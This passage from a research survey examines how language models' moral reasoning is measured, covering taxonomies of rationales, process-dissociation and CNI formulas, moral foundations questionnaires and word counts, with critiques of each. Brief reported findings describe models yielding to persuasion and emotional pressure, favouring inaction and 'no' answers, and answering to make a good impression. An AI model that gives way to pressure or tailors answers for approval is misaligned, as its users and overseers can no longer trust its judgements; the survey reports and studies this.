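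Random choice is a greater problem. When two outcomes are equally good, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, so tossing a coin is a sensible way to break the tie. Another of the study's examples pits two criminals against two women. The model's answer, explicitly framed as utilitarian, is that the numbers are equal and the decision is therefore essentially random. The judge labelled this answer "treat everyone as morally equal" and "choose at random", so an openly utilitarian argument counted as entirely deontological. Such ties occur only when the groups are equal in size, which is where MoralLens finds the most deontological reasoning, so some of that finding may come from the taxonomy.

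Equal treatment is also part of both theories. Utilitarianism counts each person's welfare equally, which is why five deaths count as worse than one. In the study's data, models that appealed to moral equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. This is unsurprising if equality is a premise of counting lives rather than a rival to it.

One of the consequentialist classifications is also doubtful. MoralLens counts saving a person because of their past contributions as consequentialist, but this rewards past conduct and affects the future only if such rewards encourage other people. MoralLens treats preferring the innocent to wrongdoers as deontological, even though that also looks back at past conduct.

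Rule consequentialism poses a more general problem because it judges acts by rules and the rules by their results. A rule consequentialist might want a self-driving car to obey traffic law because predictable cars kill fewer people overall, but MoralLens classifies appeals to law as deontological. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their consequentialist category mostly captures act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, and that some rationales could fit either theory depending on context.

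MoralLens can still show which considerations models mention and how those mentions change between conditions, because the individual labels support those findings. Saying that a model reasons as a deontologist also depends on how the labels are mapped to theories, and that mapping is weakest for some of the most natural things to say about an equal pair.

### Answers that change framework midway

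A count of rationales doesn't show where they come in an argument. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* follows the argument through four steps: identifying the moral issue, considering intentions and context, evaluating from several perspectives, and reaching a judgement. The researchers gave 1,200 scenarios to each of GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all since superseded. At each step, an LLM judge divided 100 points among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (which judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it) and contractarianism (which judges it by what self-interested people would agree to in a bargain).

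The highest-scoring theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions between steps, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. In GPT-5's answers, deontology had the highest average score at the first, second and fourth steps, and utilitarianism had the highest at the third. In Qwen 2.5's answers, deontology led at the first step, virtue ethics at the second, and utilitarianism at the third and fourth. A coder would therefore label Qwen deontological based on its typical opening but utilitarian based on its typical conclusion.

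These figures probably make the reasoning look more erratic than it is. The leading theory at a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis can put another theory ahead. All three models also moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, and the researchers concede that their instruction to evaluate "from multiple perspectives" may have led the models to compare harms and benefits. The judge found explicit justification for few of the switches, yet human annotators called 94.4% of the switches they reviewed logically justified. When annotators rated whole answers for coherence without seeing the theory labels, answers with frequent switches scored about 81 out of 100, the same as answers with none.

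Mixing theories doesn't seem to harm a model's judgement either. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, structured answers matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time when the models could use any theory, and 53.4% of the time when each answer had to use only one. Opening with deontological reasoning and ending with utilitarian reasoning may be a reasonable way to consider a problem from two sides.

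Switching between theories may still predict whether a model will revise its answer when challenged. The researchers challenged 40 answers with three kinds of persuasion: an appeal to consequences, an appeal to authority and emotional pressure. Models revised the answers that switched theories in 88.3% of trials and the consistent ones in 68.3%. The appeal to consequences accounted for most of the difference, with revision rates of 80% for answers that switched and 40% for consistent ones. The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only 20 answers, each tested three times.

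If each answer gets a single label, that label depends heavily on the coder's rule. A coder could defensibly label an answer by its dominant theory, its final theory or its first theory, but for most of these answers the three rules would not all give the same label. Scoring each step avoids this choice, but the resulting profile describes a mixture and no longer identifies a single theory that the model holds.

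### The lever and the footbridge

Inferring a model's ethical theory from its verdicts avoids having to interpret its prose. The traditional test compares two cases. In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five.

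An act utilitarian who accepts those figures should treat the cases alike. Many deontologists distinguish them, because pushing the man uses his body to save the five, whereas the person on the side track isn't needed to save them. Accepting the lever and rejecting the push is therefore evidence that the respondent isn't a simple act utilitarian. It doesn't show that the respondent accepts any particular deontological principle, since an aversion to physical violence would produce the same two verdicts. Neuman and colleagues also put the trolley problem to the chatbots in their comparison of frameworks.

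A single sacrificial case is even harder to interpret. Researchers have usually called accepting the sacrifice utilitarian and rejecting it deontological, which treats the theories as opposite ends of one scale. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of measures for high-stakes moral decisions, the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski objected that endorsing one theory does not imply rejecting the other. A person may care a great deal about both outcomes and a rule against killing, and a forced choice shows only which concern was stronger in that case.

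### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski's remedy was process dissociation, a method from memory research that compares dilemmas in which two influences conflict with dilemmas in which they agree. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives an example from their set, in which townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers when a baby starts to cry. In the *incongruent* version, the soldiers will kill everyone unless someone smothers the baby, so outcomes favour killing the baby but the norm against killing forbids it. In the *congruent* version, the soldiers will only put the townspeople to hard labour, so outcomes and the norm both count against killing the baby.

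The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a case with probability U. If it does not, an aversion to causing harm decides the case with probability D. If neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. In a congruent case either influence leads to rejection. In an incongruent case only the aversion to harm does. The rates of rejection are therefore:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

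P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose a model rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. U is 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30, and D is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. If another model rejects the harm in 60% of both, its U is 0 and its D is 0.60. The two models reject the harm equally often in the traditional, incongruent dilemmas, but only the first model's answers change with what is at stake.

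A model that rejects every harmful act gets a U of 0 and a D of 1. This score could come from either a principle against harm or post-training that discourages any endorsement of violence. Because a verdict can be consistent with a principle the respondent never used, *Social class and moral judgment*, a study of people, recommends describing U as a tendency to maximize outcomes and D as a tendency to reject harm, and this cautious wording also suits chatbots.

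Some evidence suggests that the two tendencies can move independently, at least in people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 20 dilemmas to measure 124 participants before and after they talked with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. The deontological chatbot raised its users' D and left their U unchanged, while the utilitarian chatbot raised U and left D unchanged. Both effects were still present two weeks later. A single scale from deontology to utilitarianism would have shown the two groups moving apart, but not which concern had changed in each. These scores describe the participants, and describing the models would require the same calculation on the chatbots' verdicts.

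### Separating norms from inaction

In both versions of the crying-baby dilemma, rejecting the harm also means doing nothing. A language model that avoids action of any kind will therefore get a high D even if it gives no particular weight to the norm against killing. The CNI model, reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, separately measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

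It adds dilemmas in which a norm requires an act instead of forbidding it, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient. In one version the treatment would save the patient and do little harm, and in another it would spread a fatal infection to many others. Each basic dilemma has four versions. The last column of this table continues the invented example and shows how often the model chooses to do nothing.

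| Norm | Benefits and costs of acting | Outcomes favour | Norm favours | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Benefits greater | Acting | Not acting | 60% |
| Forbids the act | Costs greater | Not acting | Not acting | 90% |
| Requires the act | Benefits greater | Acting | Acting | 25% |
| Requires the act | Costs greater | Not acting | Acting | 55% |

The CNI model assumes that outcomes decide a case with probability C. Otherwise the norm decides it with probability N, and if neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability I. Researchers normally fit the three values to all four rates at once. Here the numbers are tidy enough to calculate them directly:

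C = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

N = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

I = 0.25 / [(1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.50)] = 0.71

Process dissociation uses only the first two rows, which gave a D of 0.86. The full set shows that this figure combined a moderate sensitivity to norms (N = 0.50) with a preference for inaction (I = 0.71), since 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.71) rounds to 0.86. An I of 0.50 would mean no preference either way.

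The distinction matters for chatbots because they may favour inaction more than people do. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people. The models also answered "no" more often than "yes", a bias the researchers did not find in people. If every question asks whether someone should act, the CNI model cannot distinguish a habit of answering "no" from a preference for inaction. Researchers can separate the two by rewording some questions so that "yes" means doing nothing.

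Critics also object to the CNI model's theory and method. *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* describes an alternative, the CAN algorithm, which measures the preference for action or inaction across all the scenarios. In the CNI model, that preference has an effect only when neither outcomes nor norms have determined the answer.

Changing one detail of a case is a simpler test of sensitivity to consequences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares judgements of scenarios with and without a mention of an act's consequences. In a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when they learned that a ban would prevent harm, while some larger closed models reversed their preference completely, which the paper calls "hyper-utilitarian" behaviour. But models from the GPT-4 and Claude series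 also reversed completely when the added detail was about someone's "sleepless nights and anxiety", which the researchers had included as an emotional variation. Distress is also a consequence, so utilitarianism could explain both reversals, but so could a tendency to give great weight to whatever the prompt has just added.

### Two dimensions of utilitarianism

All the verdict tests so far concern harm. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that trolley dilemmas ignore the altruistic core of utilitarianism, impartial concern for everyone's well-being. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale therefore measures both *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people to benefit a larger number, and *impartial beneficence*, the willingness to promote the good of all even at great personal sacrifice.

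Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, which used the scale on people, includes the full wording. One of the four statements about instrumental harm is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. One of the five about impartial beneficence is that a person must sacrifice their own leg if nothing else could save someone else's life. A strict utilitarian should agree with both. Someone who gives most of their income to distant strangers but would never harm an innocent person scores high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm. A ruthless person may show the opposite pattern, but will look more utilitarian than the donor in a trolley dilemma.

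The scale's nine statements are a small sample, and because they are published, they may be in a language model's training data. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the scale to reduce known biases in models' answers and, with help from human experts, expands the set of statements tenfold. It still measures whether a model agrees with general claims, not what the model would choose in a particular case.

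### Several copies of a model together

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used several of these instruments to test whether discussion changes a model's judgements. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an act was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Afterwards, each copy gave a final private rating.

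In groups, all six models became more willing to accept direct, personal harm for the greater good. In the pooled results, the odds of a higher rating in personal dilemmas rose by a factor of about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch. GPT-4.1's increase was significant in groups of three but not in pairs. Groups of people show a similar shift.

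The Oxford scale was meant to show whether the groups had become more impartial or more tolerant of harm. According to the paper's text, impartial beneficence rose significantly across the models as a whole. But if positive numbers in the table of results by model mean higher scores in groups, as the table's heading implies, impartial beneficence fell in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, and tolerance of instrumental harm rose. If the signs are reversed, these three models became more impartial and less tolerant of harm. Either way, the two dimensions moved in opposite directions in all three models, and the changes were statistically significant, so "more utilitarian" is too coarse a description of the shift.

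The CNI dilemmas don't show whether the models became more sensitive to outcomes. In the pooled results, ratings rose significantly only where acting both produced the best outcome and respected the norm (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to outcomes, the mechanism an earlier study found in human groups. But greater respect for norms or a greater readiness to act would explain the rise equally well, since outcomes and the norm both favour acting in those cases. The paper also defines this type of case as one in which acting maximizes welfare, but its discussion of Llama 3.3 associates it with the worst overall outcomes. Its character sketches of individual models, such as GPT-4.1 as "The Exception Handler", therefore need a clearer analysis to support them. The increase in accepting personal harm is better supported, so a profile of a model working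 alone may not describe several copies working together.

### Why reasons and verdicts disagree

The two methods can classify the same model very differently. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen 3 32B had a CDGAP of −0.23, the most deontological of the 12 models in the reasoning-model comparison, yet its UTILITY of 0.95 means that it almost always saved the larger group. A researcher who labelled its reasons would call it deontological, but might call it consequentialist from its choices alone. Instella 3B, before preference training, had the opposite combination. Its CDGAP was 0.26, but it saved the larger group no more often than chance. Across all the models they tested, Samway and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two measures.

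One explanation is that both theories can support the same act. An answer that favours saving five people over one may be based on the number of lives saved, or on the view that each person has an equal claim to rescue and five claims outweigh one. This overlap is especially likely in the crash dilemmas, since neither option involves using anyone as a means. An incongruent dilemma such as the crying baby separates the theories better because they support different acts.

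Counting reasons can also obscure which one determined the choice. An answer might discuss three duties at length but conclude that the number of deaths outweighs them all. CDGAP would be negative even if the judge ranked the decisive, consequentialist reason first, because the three duties below it would have a slightly larger combined weight (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08, against 1). The weighting also relies on the judge to identify the decisive reason, which may be unclear in an even-handed answer.

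Verdicts depend partly on factors unrelated to either theory. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could substantially change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A preference for one label can push UTILITY towards 0.5, and a habit of answering "no" can raise D, without making the model's reasons any more or less consequentialist or deontological.

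It is also possible that the stated reasons did not produce the verdict, which is the problem of faithfulness. Disagreement between the two labels is not enough to establish this, because a deontological argument can also support saving the larger group. The taxonomy already includes one, that everyone should be treated as morally equal. A researcher would have to rule out such an argument before concluding that Qwen 3 32B's stated reasons did not produce its verdict.

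## Measuring moral foundations by questionnaire and by wording

Moral Foundations Theory describes the moral concerns a model gives most weight to. Labelling an argument consequentialist or deontological doesn't identify these concerns, because both kinds of argument can be about preventing harm. Researchers measure the concerns either by giving the model a questionnaire or by analysing the words in its free text.

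### The original questionnaire

Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues designed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) for people. It has 30 scored items in two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, matters when they decide what is right or wrong. The ratings run from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the agreement part, they rate statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items in each part, and its score is the mean of the six ratings. Two extra, unscored items check whether respondents are answering seriously. In one, respondents rate how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone was good at math.

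The loyalty items show how the scoring works and why it can be awkward for a chatbot. The ratings here are invented.

| Part | Loyalty item, in short | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Someone showed love for their country | 2 |
| Relevance | Someone betrayed their group | 4 |
| Relevance | Someone showed a lack of loyalty | 4 |
| Agreement | Pride in my country's history | 0 |
| Agreement | Standing by family members who have done wrong | 2 |
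| Agreement | Being a team player before expressing oneself | 3 |

The loyalty score is (2 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 3) / 6, or 2.5. The 0 for national pride is a reasonable answer from a program that has no country. If the model declines that item and the researcher averages the other five, the score rises to 3.0. If it answers 5, as a patriotic citizen might, and the other ratings stay the same, the score is 3.3.

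### What the second version changed

The MFQ-30 did not work consistently across societies, and critics said it relied too heavily on Western respondents and that a single fairness score was too crude. Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a replacement, MFQ-2, in 2023 after studies in 25 populations. It has no relevance part and consists of 36 new items, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and each score is again a mean.

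The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. Proportionality is the view that people should be rewarded in line with what they contribute. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) reprints the full list of items, and all six equality items concern equal income, resources or rewards. The fairness items in the MFQ-30 included fair treatment under the law and the denial of someone's rights. A model that favours equal rights but not equal pay could therefore score high on fairness in the MFQ-30 and low on equality in the MFQ-2. Neither questionnaire has a liberty scale, although Zangari and colleagues describe the MFQ-2 as adding one.

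### GPT-3 and PaLM

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ-30 to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, all long superseded. They asked each model every question separately, 50 times, and kept the most common answer. They varied the example rating in the prompt so that it would not steer the result. They compared the scores with those of 1,613 anonymous online volunteers, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean students, dividing each group into liberals, moderates and conservatives.

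Their distance measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's score and the group's average on the five foundations, so it ranges from 0 to 25. The table gives the distances between the online volunteers and DaVinci2, the GPT-3 version studied most closely, with and without a sentence assigning the model a political identity.

| Identity in the prompt | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
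|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

Without an assigned identity, DaVinci2 was closest to conservatives, differing from them by an average of about a quarter of a point per foundation. Three of the other four models were also closest to a conservative group, though PaLM's result was nearly a tie (0.90 from Korean conservatives and 0.93 from Korean moderates). The exception, DaVinci3, the version that Abdulhai and colleagues believe OpenAI had trained with human feedback, was closest to Korean moderates.

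These results are weak evidence of a conservative outlook. In the human samples, liberals rate care and fairness well above the other foundations, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. A respondent that gives similar ratings to everything will therefore look conservative, and DaVinci2's default scores were fairly even. The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with a conservative default, because telling the model it was conservative doubled its distance from real conservatives. This prompt lowered the model's fairness score, although conservatives in the sample rated fairness highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

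### Judging other people's conduct

Respondents can also judge other people's behaviour instead of answering a questionnaire about themselves. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios in which someone violates one foundation or merely breaks a social convention. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. In an authority scenario, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

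Kirgis tested 21 models from six developers, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all since superseded. The human baseline came from a 2015 study by Scott Clifford and colleagues, whose sample Kirgis describes as nationally representative of Americans. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each scenario. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he averaged the model's three most likely ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

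The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity) more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Models from the same developer tended to give similar judgements. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

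Kirgis calls the findings preliminary because they rest on few answers per model and one human sample. The clustering is consistent with an effect of post-training, but he did not compare models before and after it.

### MFQ-2 in eight languages

Aksoy gave MFQ-2 to four small or older models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, repeating the questionnaire 100 times in each language. This is a selection of the mean scores:

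| Model and language | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, English | 4.90 | 2.79 | 4.18 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 4.12 | 2.67 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 2.67 |
| Mistral NeMo, English | 3.36 | 2.70 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 4.92 | 2.99 | 4.42 | 4.06 | 3.68 | 3.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Russian | 4.99 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 4.40 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
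| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Spanish | 3.90 | 2.11 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.74 |

In English, all four models scored highest on care. Three also scored much higher on proportionality than on equality, but the gap was small for Mistral NeMo. A single fairness score would have hidden these gaps.

For the human comparison, Aksoy drew 100 respondents at random from Atari's data for each of six languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi, which had too few respondents. With the six languages combined, GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority. It differed most on care, averaging about 4.6. Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.9 on care, not significantly different from the human score. Mistral NeMo differed significantly from people on every foundation. Combining languages can hide errors that cancel out, and Aksoy reports larger gaps in Arabic and Japanese than in English.

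Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms on all of them. However, the last two rows of the table show that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 1.0 and 2.1 points higher in Russian than in Spanish on every foundation. A difference in moral culture would be more likely to raise scores on some foundations and lower them on others, so the higher scores could simply mean that the model endorses statements more readily in Russian.

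### Models tested in 2026

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the MFQ-30 and six other questionnaires to nine models in April 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Each model completed the questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese. Several developers have since released stronger models.

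The models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on purity, authority and loyalty, though DeepSeek V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity. Answering in Chinese tended to raise scores for purity, loyalty and authority and lower them for fairness. The researchers compared the models with people only on a personality questionnaire, so their results don't show whether these models score lower on loyalty than people do.

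Many answers were also missing. A program asked each question up to five times and kept the first valid rating, but 15.33% of the MFQ-30 items still had no valid answer. The rate was higher for loyalty items (26.67%) and purity items (21.67%). The researchers averaged the remaining ratings, so the score for a binding foundation often used fewer than six items. As the worked example showed, leaving out one item can change a loyalty score by half a point.

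In June, Shao and colleagues repeated the tests with a reworded prompt that had the same meaning. Ratings on the MFQ-30 changed more than those on any of the other six questionnaires. Developers may also have updated the models in the two months between the tests, which could account for some of the change.

### Counting moral words

Researchers can analyse free text with any of several dictionaries of moral words. According to Zangari and colleagues, the original Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009 has 324 words, divided among the virtues and vices of the five foundations. A second version, from 2019, has 2,014 words and puts each in a single category. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2021 instead gives words weights, so one word can count partly towards several foundations.

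Suppose a chatbot answers the Heinz dilemma as follows: "Heinz should take the drug to alleviate his wife's anguish. Some people fear that excusing him would invite anarchy. The inventor will say, 'Nobody cheats me,' but saving a life does not betray anyone." This count uses only five sample words from the 2019 dictionary:

| Word | Category | Foundation | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| alleviate | Care | Care | Part of the reason for the verdict |
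| anguish | Harm | Care | Part of the reason for the verdict |
| anarchy | Subversion | Authority | Other people's fear, not endorsed |
| cheats | Cheating | Fairness | Quotation from the inventor |
| betray | Cheating | Fairness | Negated |

The count gives a profile of 40% care, 40% fairness and 20% authority. A human coder looking for the reason behind the verdict would find only care. The dictionary also puts "betray" under cheating, although many readers would associate betrayal with loyalty. If the chatbot had written "She will die without it", the dictionary would have matched none of those words, even though the sentence is plainly about harm.

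Weighting words helps with "betray", which could count towards both fairness and loyalty, but not with negation, because "does not betray" and "would betray" contain the same word. The errors may not cancel out over many answers, because chatbots often list opposing views before reaching a verdict. A word count can therefore make them look more concerned with authority and loyalty than their reasons justify.

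Kirgis used a more flexible method, FrameAxis. It relies on an embedding, which represents words as points in a numerical space, with words used in similar contexts close together. For each foundation, FrameAxis defines a line between its vice words and its virtue words, then scores a text by how strongly its words align with that line. A word can therefore count even if it isn't in the dictionary. Kirgis applied this to the comments models wrote after their ratings and found that xAI's models used less language of care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the models commented on the same scenarios, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. But a score built from individual words does not show whether the model endorses or rejects a concern.

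### Labelled texts and classifiers

The largest collections of labelled text for training a classifier include the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, with 35,108 posts, and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, with 16,123 comments. Zangari and colleagues reproduce one example, a post supporting protests and civil disobedience that is labelled "loyalty" and "subversion". Subversion is a vice in moral foundations theory, but the writer of the post approves of it. Even a correct label may therefore identify the subject of a text without showing which side the writer takes.

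Researchers often build a classifier from BERT, an earlier kind of language model that converts a passage into numbers. They add a final layer with one output for each label, then train the model to match the human labels. A multi-label classifier can assign both labels to the protest post instead of only one.

Because BERT processes the whole passage at once, a classifier built on it can learn that "does not betray" and "would betray" mean different things, but only if its training examples include enough such cases. Social-media posts are also poor training examples for classifying chatbot answers. The Moral Integrity Corpus of 2022 contains about 38,000 exchanges with chatbots, but their replies were much shorter and simpler than those of current systems.

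### Whether the items belong together

Adding up six loyalty ratings makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers check this in people by testing whether respondents who rate one loyalty item highly tend to rate the others highly too. *Factor analysis* estimates how many underlying dimensions are needed to explain the patterns in the ratings. The theory predicts five for the MFQ-30. Zangari and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which five dimensions fitted the answers better than two or three, but still not very well, so the human standard is itself imperfect.

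Deciding what counts as a respondent is harder for chatbots. Repeating the questionnaire with one model does not produce a population, because the differences between runs come only from random sampling or changes to the prompt. Some answers may not vary at all. In tests by Abdulhai and colleagues, DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time to five of the first ten questions.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) instead treated 50 models as separate respondents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 34 answered every item on the MFQ-30. The researchers kept a dimension only if it accounted for more variation than they would expect from random numbers, which left two dimensions rather than five. The two might correspond to the individualizing and binding foundations, but finding two dimensions isn't enough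 to show this. The estimate is also fragile because it uses only 34 models for 32 items, apparently including the two that check for serious answers.

The vignette results partly support the theory's grouping of the foundations. Kirgis found that loyalty, authority and sanctity scores rose and fell together across models, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. The theory also predicts that care and fairness go together, but they were only weakly related. Care was instead strongly related to authority and sanctity. Kirgis suggests this is because all developers try to prevent toxic output, whatever other values they promote. On this evidence, adding a model's care and fairness scores into one "individualizing" score would combine two measures that vary largely separately.

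### Agreement, feelings and good impressions

Neither the MFQ-30 nor the MFQ-2 has reverse-scored items to guard against *agreement bias*, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, so a model that agrees readily will score higher on every foundation. This could explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher in Russian than in Spanish on all of them. Aksoy may have added to the problem by telling models not to write any negative sentences about the subject of the prompt, because the lowest option on the scale, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence.

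A researcher can reduce this bias by subtracting a model's average rating from each of its foundation scores, which leaves only the relative emphasis. In the example above, GPT-3.5 Turbo's raw care score is higher in Russian than in Spanish, but it is only 0.7 above the model's average in Russian, compared with 1.1 above it in Spanish.

Models also differ in how readily they claim to have feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each of 45 questionnaires to one score per model and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in those scores. The questionnaires cover subjects as different as anxiety, empathy and political attitudes, so much of the apparent difference between models on one trait may reflect a more general way of answering. To interpret the component, the researchers had three psychology interns rate 300 items on six properties without seeing the models'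 answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. The six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so this interpretation is incomplete.

The study used the MFQ-30, but the problem may be worse with the MFQ-2, which has at least one item about feeling upset, pained, happy or uneasy for every foundation except authority. A model trained to deny having feelings could therefore score lower on the other five foundations for reasons unrelated to morality, making authority look relatively important.

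Socially desirable answering is harder to separate from moral concern. In the nine-model study by Shao and colleagues, models generally gave prosocial answers across all types of questionnaires and rejected dominance and cruelty. They may have learned which answers make an assistant look good. Agreeing that compassion is a crucial virtue makes a good impression on almost anyone, but agreeing that men and women have different roles in society may not. A model that gives only answers likely to make a good impression would therefore score high on care and lower on authority.

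A score would be more convincing if it predicted something beyond the questionnaire. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this by asking DaVinci2 to donate to a children's charity after prompts chosen to raise particular foundation scores. It gave an average of $144.87 with the prompt that maximized its loyalty score and $88.09 with the one that maximized its care score, compared with $92.66 without a prompt. They interpret this as a link between moral scores and behaviour. But the prompts may have changed the donations directly, regardless of their effect on the scores. The loyalty prompt told the model that it would sacrifice itself for its country, which could easily imply generosity. Telling it that it was politically conservative reduced the average to $23.93, even though the prompts for loyalty and authority, the foundations most associated with conservatives, had raised it.

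### Whether the profile is politically liberal

Kirgis describes the models' vignette ratings as having a liberal slant because American liberals tend to put care and fairness above the binding foundations. This is reasonable as a comparison with people, since the models judged harm and unfairness more harshly than the American sample did, and disloyalty and disobedience more leniently. Liberals differ from conservatives in the same direction.

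Inferring a political outlook from that resemblance is less secure. In people, moral scores are associated with political views because both develop over the same life, within the same upbringing, religion and community. Models may have the same scores for other reasons, such as their role as assistants. A chatbot has no country, parents or commanding officer, so several items about loyalty and authority do not apply to it, and post-training rewards it for avoiding harm and treating users equally. An assistant could therefore have this profile without favouring any party or policy.

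The role explains low questionnaire scores better than it explains responses to the vignettes, which concern other people's families and employers. Kirgis offers another hypothesis for the vignette results: loyalty scenarios often set loyalty against honesty, a trait that developers deliberately encourage. The employee who tells competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but may also be telling the truth. A model that weights honesty heavily would judge him leniently regardless of its political leaning.

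The wording of the task matters too. On MFQ-2, GPT-4o mini's loyalty and authority scores did not differ significantly from people's. On the vignettes, the models Kirgis tested, including the larger GPT-4o, were generally more lenient than people about violations of both. The models and human samples also differed between the two comparisons, so the instrument may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, a liberal profile on one instrument is not enough to show that a model would have one on another.

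Researchers could test the honesty explanation by writing loyalty scenarios in which the disloyal act, such as abandoning a teammate who needs help, is not also honest. If models judged these acts as harshly as people do, their leniency in the original scenarios would probably reflect the weight their judgments give to honesty. If models were still more lenient than people, the comparison with liberals would be harder to dismiss.

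## Assigning Kohlberg's stages

Unlike the moral foundations, Kohlberg's stages form a ranking, so researchers who place a model at stage 5 are both describing its reasons and ranking them above those most adults give. Psychologists mainly find a person's stage by asking them either to give their own reasons or to rank reasons written by someone else. Studies of language models have borrowed from both methods, and their results are hard to compare.

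### Producing reasons and ranking them

In Kohlberg's interviews, the interviewer presented a dilemma such as Heinz's, asked what Heinz should do and kept asking why. The interviewer then changed the case, asking whether Heinz should steal the drug if he doesn't love his wife, or if the dying person is a stranger. Someone who has only picked up an impressive phrase may struggle to apply it to the new version.

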